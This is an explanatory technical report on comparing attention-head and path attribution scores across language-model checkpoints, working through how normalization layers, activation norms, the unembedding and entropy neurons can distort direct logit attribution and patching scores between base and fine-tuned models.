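# Comparing attention-head and path attribution scores across model checkpoints: what distorts the comparison and how to correct for it

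## What the scores measure, and when two checkpoints count as working the same way

An attribution score estimates how much one internal part of a neural network contributes to a given output. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, researchers score a language model's attention heads, or the paths between them, to find the few that matter for a task. Some repeat the scoring at several checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, such as a base model and its fine-tuned version or successive steps of one training run. A head that scores 1.5 before fine-tuning and 0.6 afterwards may still be doing exactly the same job, because training can change other things that affect its score: the size of the other activations in the network, the layer that turns activations into predictions, the model's confidence and, for approximate scores,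 the approximation error.

### Heads, writes and logits

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. At each position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding of the token there. Every later component adds a vector, called its write, to the stream. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP (a small feed-forward network). At each position, an attention head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then writes a weighted sum of linearly transformed information from them. An MLP works on one position at a time. Because every component acts on the stream by addition, the final stream is the embedding plus all the writes.

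A normalization layer rescales the stream before it enters a component. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, omits the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The model computes the divisor, called the normalization scale, separately for every token. After a last normalization of the final stream, the unembedding, a matrix with one column per vocabulary token, produces one number for each of those tokens, called a logit. Softmax then converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials.

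### The indirect-object task

The standard small example in this field is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this. Its metric was the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. The model ranked the correct name above the other in 99.3% of cases, although it gave the correct name a mean probability of only 49%. Because the softmax denominator cancels, a logit difference between two tokens is also the difference in their log probabilities. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

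Wang and colleagues attributed most of the behaviour to 26 heads. Three of them, which they named Name Mover Heads, attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy that name towards the output. Two Negative Name Mover Heads instead lower the logit of the name they attend to.

Finding such heads requires a contrast between two prompts. The clean prompt is the sentence above. The corrupted prompt changes only the detail that determines the answer. For example, if the second clause has "Mary gave a drink to", the right answer becomes "John". Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses a pair of this kind, while Wang and colleagues put three unrelated names into the corrupted sentence, so that no name is the right answer. If the logit difference (always "Mary" minus "John") is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, the clean-corrupted gap is 6. The contrast does not measure anything the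 two prompts share. Both call for a name, for example, so a patching experiment on this pair cannot find the heads that detect that a name is due, and fine-tuning could have changed how the model does this without changing any score.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is the most direct score. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces a single activation with its value from the other prompt, recomputes the rest of the network, and records how much the metric changes. If inserting a head's clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference from −3 to −1.5, the head scores 1.5 logits, or a quarter of the gap. This is a total effect because it includes how later components respond.

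Researchers patch in one of two directions. Nanda inserts clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising), which tests whether one activation is enough to restore the answer. Wang and colleagues, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) in *AtP*, insert corrupted activations into the clean run (noising), which tests how much worse the answer gets without the clean activation. Kramár and colleagues also take the absolute value of the effect. That is reasonable for finding important components in one model, but it hides changes of sign between checkpoints. A head with an effect of +0.8 on the correct answer before training and -0.8 afterwards gets the same score at both checkpoints.

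### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution (DLA) needs no second prompt. It follows from the additive structure of the stream. Write the final stream as a sum of writes c, and let u be the unembedding column for "Mary" minus the column for "John", with each entry multiplied by the matching gain of the final LayerNorm. The logit difference is then

sum over all writes of (c − mean(c)) · u / scale, plus a constant,

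and the score of one component is its own term in that sum:

DLA(c) = (c − mean(c)) · u / scale.

RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so that term drops out. The constant comes from the LayerNorm bias and any unembedding bias, so it is not attributed to any component. It is not always small. Nanda reports that in GPT-2 small it favours "John" by about 1 logit, compared with a total difference of about 3, and that averaging over prompts with the names swapped cancels it.

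In a four-dimensional example, a head writes (2, 1, 0, 1), everything else in the stream adds up to (0, 1, −2, −3), and u is (1, 0, −2, 0). The final stream is (2, 2, −2, −2), with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so the logit difference (leaving the constant aside) is (2 + 4) / 2 = 3. The head's output has mean 1. Subtracting it gives (1, 0, −1, 0), whose dot product with u is 3, and dividing by the standard deviation gives a DLA of 1.5. The rest of the stream supplies the other 1.5.

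The formula treats the scale as fixed, but the scale depends on the head's write, so DLA only approximates the effect of removing the write. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared projections of this general type (the write times the unembedding) with direct effects measured by intervention. The two agreed closely in pattern but differed in magnitude. This is reassuring for a study of one model, but comparisons of checkpoints need care because they rely on magnitudes.

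Published versions of DLA also differ. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) holds the denominator of the final normalization fixed, as in the formula above. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) replaces the derivative of the final normalization with the identity matrix, which removes the scale from the score. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) ignores layer normalization when it splits a logit among heads, and Wang and colleagues concede in a footnote that their dot products lack the proper scaling. Omitting the scale does little harm within one prompt, because it multiplies every head's score by the same number and so preserves their order, provided the gains and the mean subtraction are kept. But that number can differ between two checkpoints, which changes every head's score.

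### Attribution patching and path patching

Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching from a gradient. For an activation a and a metric m, the score is

(gradient of m with respect to a) · (a_clean − a_corrupted).

Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted run, which estimates the effect of inserting the clean value. Kramár and colleagues take it on the clean run and reverse the difference, which estimates the effect of inserting the corrupted value. In a linear network, the two estimates would differ only in sign. But suppose the metric is the square of a single activation that equals 1 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the clean one. The true change is 8. The gradient is 2 at the corrupted value, which gives an estimate of 4, and 6 at the clean value, which gives an estimate of 12. Scores from two checkpoints or two studies are therefore comparable only if the gradient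 was taken on the same type of run, clean or corrupted, for both.

Path patching replaces activations only along a chosen route, such as from one head to the queries of a later head, and holds the other routes at their original values.

| Score | Question it answers | Forward and backward passes, per checkpoint and prompt pair |
|---|---|---|
| DLA | How far does this write push the answer directly, with no later component in between? | One forward pass on a single prompt, for all components together |
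| Activation patching | How far does the answer move in total if this activation comes from the other prompt? | One forward pass per component, after the runs that store the activations |
| Attribution patching | The same question, to first order | Two forward passes and one backward pass, for all components together |
| Path patching | How much of the effect travels along this route? | Four forward passes for one route; the two that store activations also serve other routes |

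Gradient estimates are so common because they take far less compute than activation patching. Nanda estimates that attribution patching of every head at every position in GPT-2 XL, on a 100-token prompt, takes about 30,000 times less compute than activation patching. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could patch in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt. Studying twenty checkpoints takes twenty times as much compute with either method.

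The same head can score very differently depending on which effect is measured. The Name Mover Heads have the largest positive direct effects in GPT-2 small, but when Wang and colleagues knocked them all out together (by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names), the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Kramár and colleagues describe a related case, in which a component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so its total effect is small even though each of the two is substantial.

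Even two methods designed to answer the same question can disagree. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) scored the heads and MLPs of five models on six tasks with two gradient-type methods. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, and RelP replaces the gradient with a relevance signal that it passes back through the layers. On the same example in the same model, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.36, where 1 would mean identical order. When circuits were built from the top-scoring components, the two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap (shared components divided by all components in either circuit) of 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks, both scored with EAP-IG, overlapped more, at 0.56. Changing the method can thus alter the list of important components more than changing the task does,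 so comparing a base model scored with one method to a fine-tuned model scored with another has no value.

### Four senses of "no change"

A researcher who says that fine-tuning left a model unchanged on a task may mean that the model kept the same logits up to a constant, the same probabilities, the same top token, or the same role for each component.

Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities, because the softmax cancels it out. As Ferrando and colleagues note, logits have no absolute scale. A checkpoint can therefore raise the logit of "Mary" by 2 without any change in behaviour, if all other logits also rise by 2. This shift may change a DLA score for the logit of "Mary" alone, but it cannot change a score for the logit difference.

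Conversely, if two checkpoints give the same probability to every token, their logits on that prompt can differ only by a constant, because a logit is a log probability plus a term that all tokens share. Comparing probabilities across the whole vocabulary is therefore equivalent to comparing logits up to a constant, which may vary from prompt to prompt. In practice, the two comparisons can give different results because researchers seldom check the whole vocabulary. For example, suppose the correct answer, "Mary", keeps a probability of 0.49 while half the probability of "John" moves to "the". The probability of the correct answer hasn't changed, but the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" has risen by log 2, or about 0.69.

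Accuracy measures agreement on the top token, which is a much weaker condition. Doubling every logit keeps all tokens in the same order, but it raises a logit difference of 3.56 to 7.12 and makes "Mary" more than 1,200 times as probable as "John" instead of 35 times. Two checkpoints with identical accuracy can therefore have scores that differ by a factor of two because of logit scale alone.

A component, such as an attention head, keeps its role across checkpoints if it still takes the same information from the same positions and its write still has the same effect downstream. Comparing outputs can't show whether this is true, even when the outputs match exactly. Swapping the weights of two heads in one layer, for example, leaves the model's function unchanged, but each head number now refers to a different role. Outputs can also change while every head keeps its role, as when the unembedding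 grows and makes the model more confident.

There is good evidence that models with the same behaviour can work differently. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built transformers by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. They used six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 variants of each. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate. Trained networks can also solve the same task in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined small networks that had learned addition modulo a fixed number. Earlier work had found an algorithm called the Clock in such networks, but networks of similar structure tended to learn another, the Pizza. The solution switched sharply between the two as width and attention strength varied.

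For the indirect-object task, Sun and Toneva cite earlier studies which found that GPT-2 models share one circuit and that Pythia models, from a different developer, share another. Their own measure, congruity, is high when the similarity of internal representations does not distinguish two models' implementations. It averaged 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This is not fully independent support for the earlier findings, because Sun and Toneva generated their model variants by altering the components that those studies had left out of the circuit. A couple of the smaller Pythia models were also closer to GPT-2 than expected, for unclear reasons.

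All of these cases involve hand-built models or separate training runs. They show that models can behave the same way while using different mechanisms, but they do not show how often fine-tuning replaces one mechanism with another within a single model. One therefore cannot dismiss a changed score between checkpoints just because the model still gives the same answers, since the change may reflect a real difference in how it reaches them.

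### Confounds

A confound is a change in a score that has some cause other than a change in what the component contributes to the computation. The clearest cases come from function-preserving rewrites, which are weight changes that leave the model's output the same on every input. For example, if a model normalizes the residual stream before every component and before the unembedding, then doubling the embedding and every component's output weights and biases doubles the residual stream everywhere. Each normalization layer divides the factor of two back out (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the scale), so every head receives the same input as before. DLA doubles for every head if it omits the normalization scale, but doesn't change if it includes it. Attribution patching scores don't change either, because the activation difference doubles while the gradient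 halves.

Other confounds go along with a real change in the model, so whether a score change counts as a confound depends on the claim the score is used to support. If fine-tuning doubles the unembedding, every logit difference doubles, and so does every head's DLA. The model has become more confident, but it would be wrong to claim that a particular Name Mover Head now does more of the copying.

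The definition depends on a disputable judgement about what counts as the same contribution. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) faces this problem with segments of the input text instead of heads. It ranks the segments by attribution score in a base model and in a fine-tuned one, and measures how well the two rankings agree. The test assumes that a passage which contributes to the answer still contributes after the model has learned the same fact in its weights, so a faithful method should rank it the same in both models. This assumption is questionable because a model that has memorized a fact may depend less on the passage that states it, and a method that changed the passage's ranking would then be right. The same difficulty applies to heads. Calling a changed score a confound requires evidence that the contribution stayed the same, and a prior expectation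 that it should have is not enough.

It is best to gather that evidence in a fixed order, because the later checks rely on the earlier ones. Activation norms and normalization scales come first, since they affect DLA and every gradient. The output layer and the metric come next, because they set the units of all the scores. The next step is to measure the error of the gradient approximation separately in each checkpoint, and then to check that any path patching used the same routes and replacement activations in both. A normalization that puts the scores on a common scale can be soundly chosen only after these checks. Controls come last, to test whether the remaining difference is larger than the method would produce between checkpoints whose components do the same work.

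## Checking activation norms and normalization layers

Two checkpoints can give the same logits on every input even though every activation in one is twice as large as in the other. If a score differs between two such checkpoints, the difference comes only from the size of the activations. Fine-tuning rarely scales activations this uniformly, and uneven changes are harder to handle because they can alter even scores that uniform scaling leaves unchanged.

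### Rewrites that change norms but not outputs

The doubling works with any positive factor k in a pre-norm model, where each attention layer and MLP takes a normalized copy of the residual stream as input. If the embeddings and the output weights and biases of every head and MLP are multiplied by k, the whole stream becomes k times as large, and each normalization layer divides k out.

The small constant ε in the normalization scale, √(variance + ε), matters only if k shrinks the stream so much that its variance approaches ε. In models with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2, the gain and bias of the final LayerNorm must also be divided by k. These models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so scaling it by k would otherwise multiply the logits by k.

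If the original model computes the metric m(r) from the stream r, the rewritten model computes m(r/k), so its gradient at kr is the old gradient divided by k. This offsets the growth of the activation difference in attribution patching. In DLA the factor k appears in both the write and the scale:

(k × c) · u / (k × scale) = c · u / scale.

Activation patching and path patching scores also stay the same if the inserted activation comes from the same checkpoint, because the activation and the residual stream around it have grown by the same factor, k. If a researcher instead inserts a head's output from the original model into the rewritten one, the inserted vector is too small by a factor of k.

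*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), which follows unusually large activations through training, describes the size of the residual stream in pre-norm models as having almost no effect on the forward pass but a significant effect on the backward pass. This is consistent with the algebra above, where the outputs stay the same while the gradients with respect to the writes shrink. Two checkpoints that differ by such a rewrite therefore behave identically now but would respond differently to further training.

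Dividing one entry's gain and bias in the final normalization by s and multiplying the matching unembedding weights by s also leaves the logits unchanged. Suppose the gains are (2, 1), the unembedding column for "Mary" minus the column for "John" is (1, 1), and a head writes (3, 1). Ignoring the normalization scale, the head's projection onto the column difference is 7 with the gains and 4 without them. If training moves the factor of two in the first entry from the gain to the unembedding, the gains become (1, 1) and the column difference becomes (2, 1). The projection with the gains is still 7, but the projection without them rises from 4 to 7.

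A head's value matrix produces the vectors that the head averages over positions, and its output matrix turns that average into what the head writes to the residual stream. Multiplying the value weights and biases by c and dividing the output matrix by c doesn't change what the head writes, but it multiplies the averaged values by c and divides the gradient with respect to them by c. Where several heads share one value matrix, as in the Qwen2.5 models, all their output matrices must be divided by c. Unless the model normalizes queries and keys separately, they can be rescaled in the same way, because attention depends only on their product.

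In LayerNorm models, unlike RMSNorm models, adding the same number to every entry of a write also has no effect, because each LayerNorm subtracts the mean. In the earlier DLA example, the write (2, 1, 0, 1) has norm 2.45 and its centred version (1, 0, −1, 0) has norm 1.41, but both have the same effect on every later component.

The table collects the effects of the three rescalings, assuming separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

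| Quantity | Every write × k | Factor s moved from final gain to unembedding | Factor c moved from output to value matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of a head's write | × k | same | same |
| Norm of the averaged values | same | same | × c |
| Norm of the gradient with respect to the write | ÷ k | same | same |
| Write times unembedding, without gain or scale | × k | × s | same |
| Write times unembedding, with gain but without scale | × k | same | same |
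| DLA with gain and scale | same | same | same |
| Direct effect, activation patching, attribution patching, path patching | same | same | same |

Raw activation norms, gradient norms, and projections that omit the gain or the scale are therefore unsafe for comparing checkpoints, because they can differ even when the computation has not changed. The same rewrites can also serve as a placebo test of a whole scoring pipeline.

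### Folding the gains into the weights

Software can remove the ambiguity in the gains by folding them into the weights that read the normalized stream. It multiplies each weight by the gain of the stream entry it reads, adds the product of the weights and the LayerNorm bias to the reading layer's bias, and then sets the gain to 1 and the LayerNorm bias to 0. A gain in front of an attention layer goes into the query, key and value matrices, and the final gain goes into the unembedding. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this before analysing individual neurons. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that the mean subtraction can also be folded into neighbouring layers, but the division by the normalization scale cannot, because the scale differs from token to token.

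Folding changes a model's weights without changing its function, so it helps only if the researcher applies it to both checkpoints. A folded base model and an unfolded fine-tuned model would appear to have different unembeddings even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. In GPT-2, folding also unties the embedding and unembedding matrices, because it multiplies the gain into the unembedding but not the embedding. Folding leaves two of the freedoms in place, the common factor k and the trade between value and output matrices.

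### When norms change unevenly

Training can enlarge some writes and leave others alone. No function-preserving rewrite describes that, because the mixture of writes in the stream changes. A model with two writes and two dimensions is enough to show what happens to the scores. Let the metric be

M(r) = u · r / |r|,

which is the logit difference of an RMSNorm model with the gains and a constant factor absorbed into u. Let u = (10, 0), and let the stream be the sum of a = (3, 0), which points towards the answer, and b = (0, 4), which is at right angles to it. The stream is (3, 4), its length is 5, and M is 30 / 5 = 6.

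DLA gives a a score of 6 and b a score of 0. Removing a takes M from 6 to 0, a direct effect of 6. Removing b leaves the stream (3, 0), for which M is 10, so the direct effect of b is −4. Although b never pushes towards either answer, it lengthens the stream, and the normalization then shrinks what a contributes. The gradient of M at (3, 4) is

u/|r| − (u · r) r/|r|³ = (2, 0) − (0.72, 0.96) = (1.28, −0.96).

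Multiplying it by the writes gives 3.84 for a and −3.84 for b.

Suppose that in a second checkpoint, b has doubled to (0, 8) and u has grown by a factor of 1.709. The stream is then (3, 8), with length 8.54, and M is again 6.

| Score | a, first checkpoint | a, second checkpoint | b, first checkpoint | b, second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct effect (removal) | 6 | 6 | −4 | −11.09 |
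| Gradient times write | 3.84 | 5.26 | −3.84 | −5.26 |

DLA alone shows no change between the checkpoints. The removal scores correctly show that the second checkpoint depends much more on b to limit its confidence. On an input where b is absent, the first checkpoint gives a logit difference of 10 and the second gives 17.09. The gradient scores suggest that a contributes 37% more than before, although its write, DLA and direct effect are all unchanged.

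The gradient scores are correct, but they measure how much M would change if a write grew by a small percentage. Enlarging a by 1% raises M by about 0.04 in the first checkpoint and 0.05 in the second. The increase is smaller in the first because a makes up more of the stream's length there, so enlarging a causes a larger increase in the scale that divides it.

For any write c, the gradient score is

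DLA(c) − M × (r · c) / |r|²,

where the last fraction is the write's share of the squared length of the stream. In the first checkpoint the shares are 0.36 for a and 0.64 for b, which reproduces 6 − 2.16 = 3.84 and 0 − 3.84. The direct effect has a similar form. If s is the normalization scale with the write present and s′ the scale without it, the direct effect is

DLA(c) − (M − DLA(c)) × (s/s′ − 1).

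For b in the first checkpoint, this is 0 − 6 × (5/3 − 1) = −4. The correction is large when the write affects the scale and the rest of the stream has a large logit difference to rescale. Both formulas also apply to LayerNorm if you subtract each vector's mean and M excludes the constant from the biases.

### Why the gradient scores sum to zero

The two gradient scores cancel in both checkpoints, and the cancellation is general. Consider any metric that depends on the stream r only through a normalization layer. Multiplying r by a positive number t leaves the metric as it was, so m(tr) = m(r) for every t. Differentiating with respect to t at t = 1 gives

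gradient · r = 0.

Since r is the sum of all writes to the stream so far, including the embedding, the products of the gradient with each write add up to zero, again apart from ε. These products are the attribution scores a researcher gets by using zero as the replacement activation. Baroni and colleagues describe the underlying geometry, in which normalization keeps only the direction of the stream, so the derivative along the stream is zero.

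The result applies to each normalization layer separately. For example, in edge attribution patching with a zero baseline, the scores of all connections into one head's queries at one position sum to zero. The result also holds for the whole model. Scaling every write by k does not change the output, so the derivative of the metric with respect to k is zero. By the chain rule, this derivative is the sum of gradient times write over all writes at all positions.

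Zero-baseline gradient scores therefore cannot be shares of the logit difference, because they sum to zero however confident the model is. DLA scores, by contrast, sum to the logit difference, apart from the constant. If an MLP's zero-baseline gradient score falls, the scores of other writes must rise by the same total, even if no head has changed. A plot of the heads alone hides this, because the compensating changes are in the scores of the embedding and the MLPs. Nor can each score be divided by the signed total of all the scores, since that total is zero.

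Scores that use both clean and corrupted prompts generally do not sum to zero. If the gradient comes from the corrupted run, it is at right angles to the corrupted stream, so at the final normalization the scores of all writes sum to the dot product of the gradient and the clean stream. This sum is zero if the clean stream is only a longer or shorter copy of the corrupted one, which is correct because the model would then give the same answer to both prompts.

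### How large the error is in GPT-2

Researchers can't determine from toy examples how much the normalization scale matters in a trained model. Baroni and colleagues came closest to a controlled test when they removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2 and scored heads with and without it. They kept the mean subtraction, gains and biases, but made the layer linear by replacing each token's own standard deviation with a fixed divisor, the average standard deviation at the moment of removal.

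Removing every LayerNorm at once broke the models, so Baroni and colleagues removed them one at a time while fine-tuning on OpenWebText. They started with the LayerNorms before the MLPs, then removed those before the queries and keys, those before the values, and lastly the final LayerNorm. They also added a loss term to encourage similar standard deviations across token positions. The procedure took 300 training steps for GPT-2 small and 800 for GPT-2 XL. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy with its LayerNorm intact, using the same number of steps and learning-rate schedule. This control is useful here because the original model and the ordinarily fine-tuned copy are the kind of pair whose scores researchers compare.

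The models without LayerNorm predicted text almost as well as those with it. On a filtered version of The Pile, a large text collection, their loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best same-size model with LayerNorm. They were also overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy of the predictions, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues therefore advise caution in using the new models as stand-ins for the originals.

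They then computed the DLA and the direct effect of every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token as the metric. The error is the average absolute difference between the two scores, divided by the average absolute direct effect.

| Version of GPT-2 small | Error of DLA against direct effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
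| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Ordinary fine-tune | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

The zero follows mathematically from making the final normalization linear, so it is mainly a check on the calculation. In the original and fine-tuned models, which have LayerNorm, DLA misses the direct effect by about half of that effect's typical size. The two models' intervals overlap widely, so there is no good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning made DLA less accurate, though the error may still have changed. A comparison of two checkpoints would still be valid if the 50% error affected each head identically in both, but we can't tell from the averages whether it does.

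The size of the error may also depend on the metric. By the formula above, the gap between DLA and the direct effect grows with the value of the metric on the rest of the stream. If removing a head reduces the scale by 2%, the gap is about 0.6 logits when that value is 30 and 0.06 when it is 3. A single token's logit can be far from zero, since logits have no absolute scale, whereas logit differences on the indirect-object task are around 3 or 4. DLA may therefore do better on logit differences than these figures suggest. Baroni and colleagues did not measure that case, so a researcher should compute the gap for the actual task in each checkpoint.

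Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate, even though Nanda had singled it out as a particularly awkward nonlinearity for gradient estimates. Baroni and colleagues compared attribution patching with activation patching of the residual stream before each layer, using 480 prompts of the indirect-object type. Averaged over layers, the error increased slightly (an improvement of −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082). They conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinearities, which the separate check of the gradient approximation covers.

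This result is consistent with the two-write example. Replacing a write with zero can change the length of the stream considerably, as removing b does. But clean and corrupted prompts that differ in one name probably produce streams of similar length, so the scale would cause little error. The test also covered only patches of the whole stream in GPT-2 small, and the result could differ for individual heads.

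### First tokens

Averaging activation norms over a whole prompt can mislead because a few positions can have much larger norms than the rest. In the GPT-2 medium models with LayerNorm, Baroni and colleagues found that the norm at the first position jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, nearly ten times the norm at other positions. In the version without LayerNorm, the first-position norm stays between roughly 300 and 500 throughout. Norms are also unusually large at positions that hold GPT-2's end-of-text token.

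If a 20-token prompt has a norm of 3,600 at the first position and 400 at each of the others, the average norm is 560. If training reduced only the first norm to 400, the average would fall by 29%, even though the residual stream at the position that predicts the answer had not changed. Norm comparisons should therefore use the answer position and the other positions that the task depends on, and report the first token separately.

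The large first-token norms are linked to, and may support, many heads' tendency to direct much of their attention to the first token when they have nothing useful to copy. The norm was roughly eight times smaller in the version without LayerNorm, but the share of heads giving the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% in the original model to 45.3%. A change in norm alone is therefore weak evidence of how much a mechanism has changed.

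### Neurons that act through the scale

The vector b in the example has a counterpart in trained models. Stolfo and colleagues studied entropy neurons, which are final-MLP neurons that have large output weights but barely affect any particular logit directly. Training normally penalizes large weights, so these neurons presumably do something useful. GPT-2 small's unembedding maps about a dozen of its 768 input directions to nearly zero, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into those directions. Their output increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger scale and all the logits move closer together. This makes the model less confident but leaves the order of the tokens nearly the same.

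To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in the loss, once with the scale recomputed and once with the scale held at its original value. (They call the first the total effect and the second the direct effect; in this report's terms, the first corresponds to the direct effect and the second to DLA.) The two hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and in some cases holding the scale fixed removed most of the effect. They also found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, so the mechanism is not specific to GPT-2.

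DLA gives entropy neurons scores near zero at any checkpoint, but a change in their strength changes the scores of every component that shares the normalization scale. If training weakens an entropy neuron and the scale at the answer position drops from 20 to 19, every head's DLA rises by about 5% even though no head has changed. The model has become more confident, but the heads are not the cause. Training can also change confidence through the output layer, which doesn't affect the scale and so needs a separate check.

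Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken entropy neurons. Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 medium, the fine-tuned copy and the version without LayerNorm. Fixing all three at their average activations reduced the entropy of the original model's predictions by over 3% but changed its loss by only 0.1%. The effect was similar but smaller in the fine-tuned copy, and absent without LayerNorm. In all three versions the neurons kept their large weights and their small effect on individual logits, so inspecting their weights would not have revealed the change. Baroni and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning settings weakened the neurons, and note that the set of directions the unembedding ignores had shrunk slightly, but they have not established the cause.

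### How post-training changes activation sizes

Published measurements of how post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model) changes the size of a language model's activations range from almost no change to a large and uneven one. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest single activation in Qwen2.5-7B rose by only 0.5%, from 13,248 in the base model to 13,312 in the instruction-tuned version. But the maximum is one entry at one token, so it could stay the same while typical activations changed. The paper's layer-by-layer peaks indicate that fine-tuning mainly affects late layers, which are closest to the scale that DLA uses.

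Representations can change between checkpoints even when activation norms barely do. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) examined reward models, which output a single score for a text instead of the next token. For harmful texts in one such model, the average norm of the final-layer activation was 146.42 before a control fine-tune and 145.64 afterwards. But the activations for different texts became more nearly parallel, with the norm of their average rising from 98.6% to 99.9% of their average norm. It is better to measure the norm before the final normalization layer, because that layer keeps the norm of its output almost constant.

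*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2025) found much larger changes, in weights rather than activations. The paper compared base models with their descendants using the singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. In the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math, the singular values of all the attention and MLP matrices were about 0.90 times those of the base model. In the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, they were within half a percent of the base values. In models trained to imitate long chains of reasoning, the singular values of the attention heads' output matrices were 1.36 to 1.41 times the base values, while those of the other matrices were between 0.95 and about 1.00 times the base values.

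Moving a scale factor between the value and output matrices cannot explain the weight changes in the reasoning models. In the Llama-based one, the value weights are 0.99 times their base size and the output weights are 1.41 times theirs, which gives a product of about 1.40. A function-preserving rescaling would give 1. A smaller gain before the attention layer could restore the size of the heads' writes, but it would also shrink the queries and keys and so flatten the attention weights. More likely, the heads' writes grew relative to those of the MLPs, whose output matrices hardly changed. This is the uneven case, in which DLA and gradient scores can diverge. However, products of singular values only roughly indicate the size of a write, which also depends on which directions the activations occupy.

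He and Cao regard this scaling as a kind of temperature control that leaves the model's internal logic in place. As support, they replaced a post-trained model's singular values with the base model's, multiplied by one factor for each type of matrix. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then scored 85.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 85.1% before. When they used singular values from a separately trained model instead, accuracy fell to zero. This is good evidence that post-training rescales each type of matrix almost uniformly, but weaker evidence that the rescaling is harmless to attribution scores, because accuracy can stay the same when confidence changes. In the Llama-based reasoning model, shrinking the output matrices back towards their base size spread the attention weights more widely, so the extra size did affect that model's computation.

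Some comparisons don't separate changes in the size of activations from other changes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) measures the percentage change in the residual stream between stages of post-training, at an early, a middle and a late layer, on text that works through arithmetic with carried digits. The stream changed much more from supervised fine-tuning to preference training than from preference training to the final model. However, this measure would also register a plain doubling of the stream, even though doubling alters nothing. The paper reduces the risk of counting such rescaling as a real change by also comparing which tokens each model's activations favour, which is closer to the model's behaviour.

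*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports that, in three model families, connections between components become more strongly active after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and interprets this as stronger signal propagation. This interpretation depends on how the measure of connection strength responds to the rewrites above. A measure based on raw activation size would rise if every write grew by the same factor. A product of gradient and activation would not, but it could still rise because the norms changed unevenly or because the model became more confident. If applying the k-fold rewrite to one of the models left its connection strengths unchanged, that would rule out uniform growth as the explanation.

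### Measuring the change in a given pair

Published figures vary so much between models that a researcher has to measure the pair being compared. After folding the gains in both checkpoints, and subtracting the mean from every write if the model uses LayerNorm, the researcher first records the ratio of stream norms between the checkpoints, at each layer and at the positions that matter for the task. If the ratio is the same everywhere, say 1.3, and the individual writes have grown by the same factor, the change in size is consistent with a uniform rewrite and has no effect on DLA. If the ratio rises from 1.0 in early layers to 1.3 in late ones, some writes have grown more than others.

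In the uneven case, it helps to split each DLA score into its numerator, which is the product of the head's write and u, and its denominator, the normalization scale. Suppose a head's DLA falls from 1.5 to 1.2. If the numerator is unchanged and the scale has risen from 20 to 25, the whole drop comes from the scale, and the larger scale has also reduced every other head's DLA on that prompt by 20%. If the scale is unchanged, the numerator has fallen by 20%, either because the head writes something different or because u has changed.

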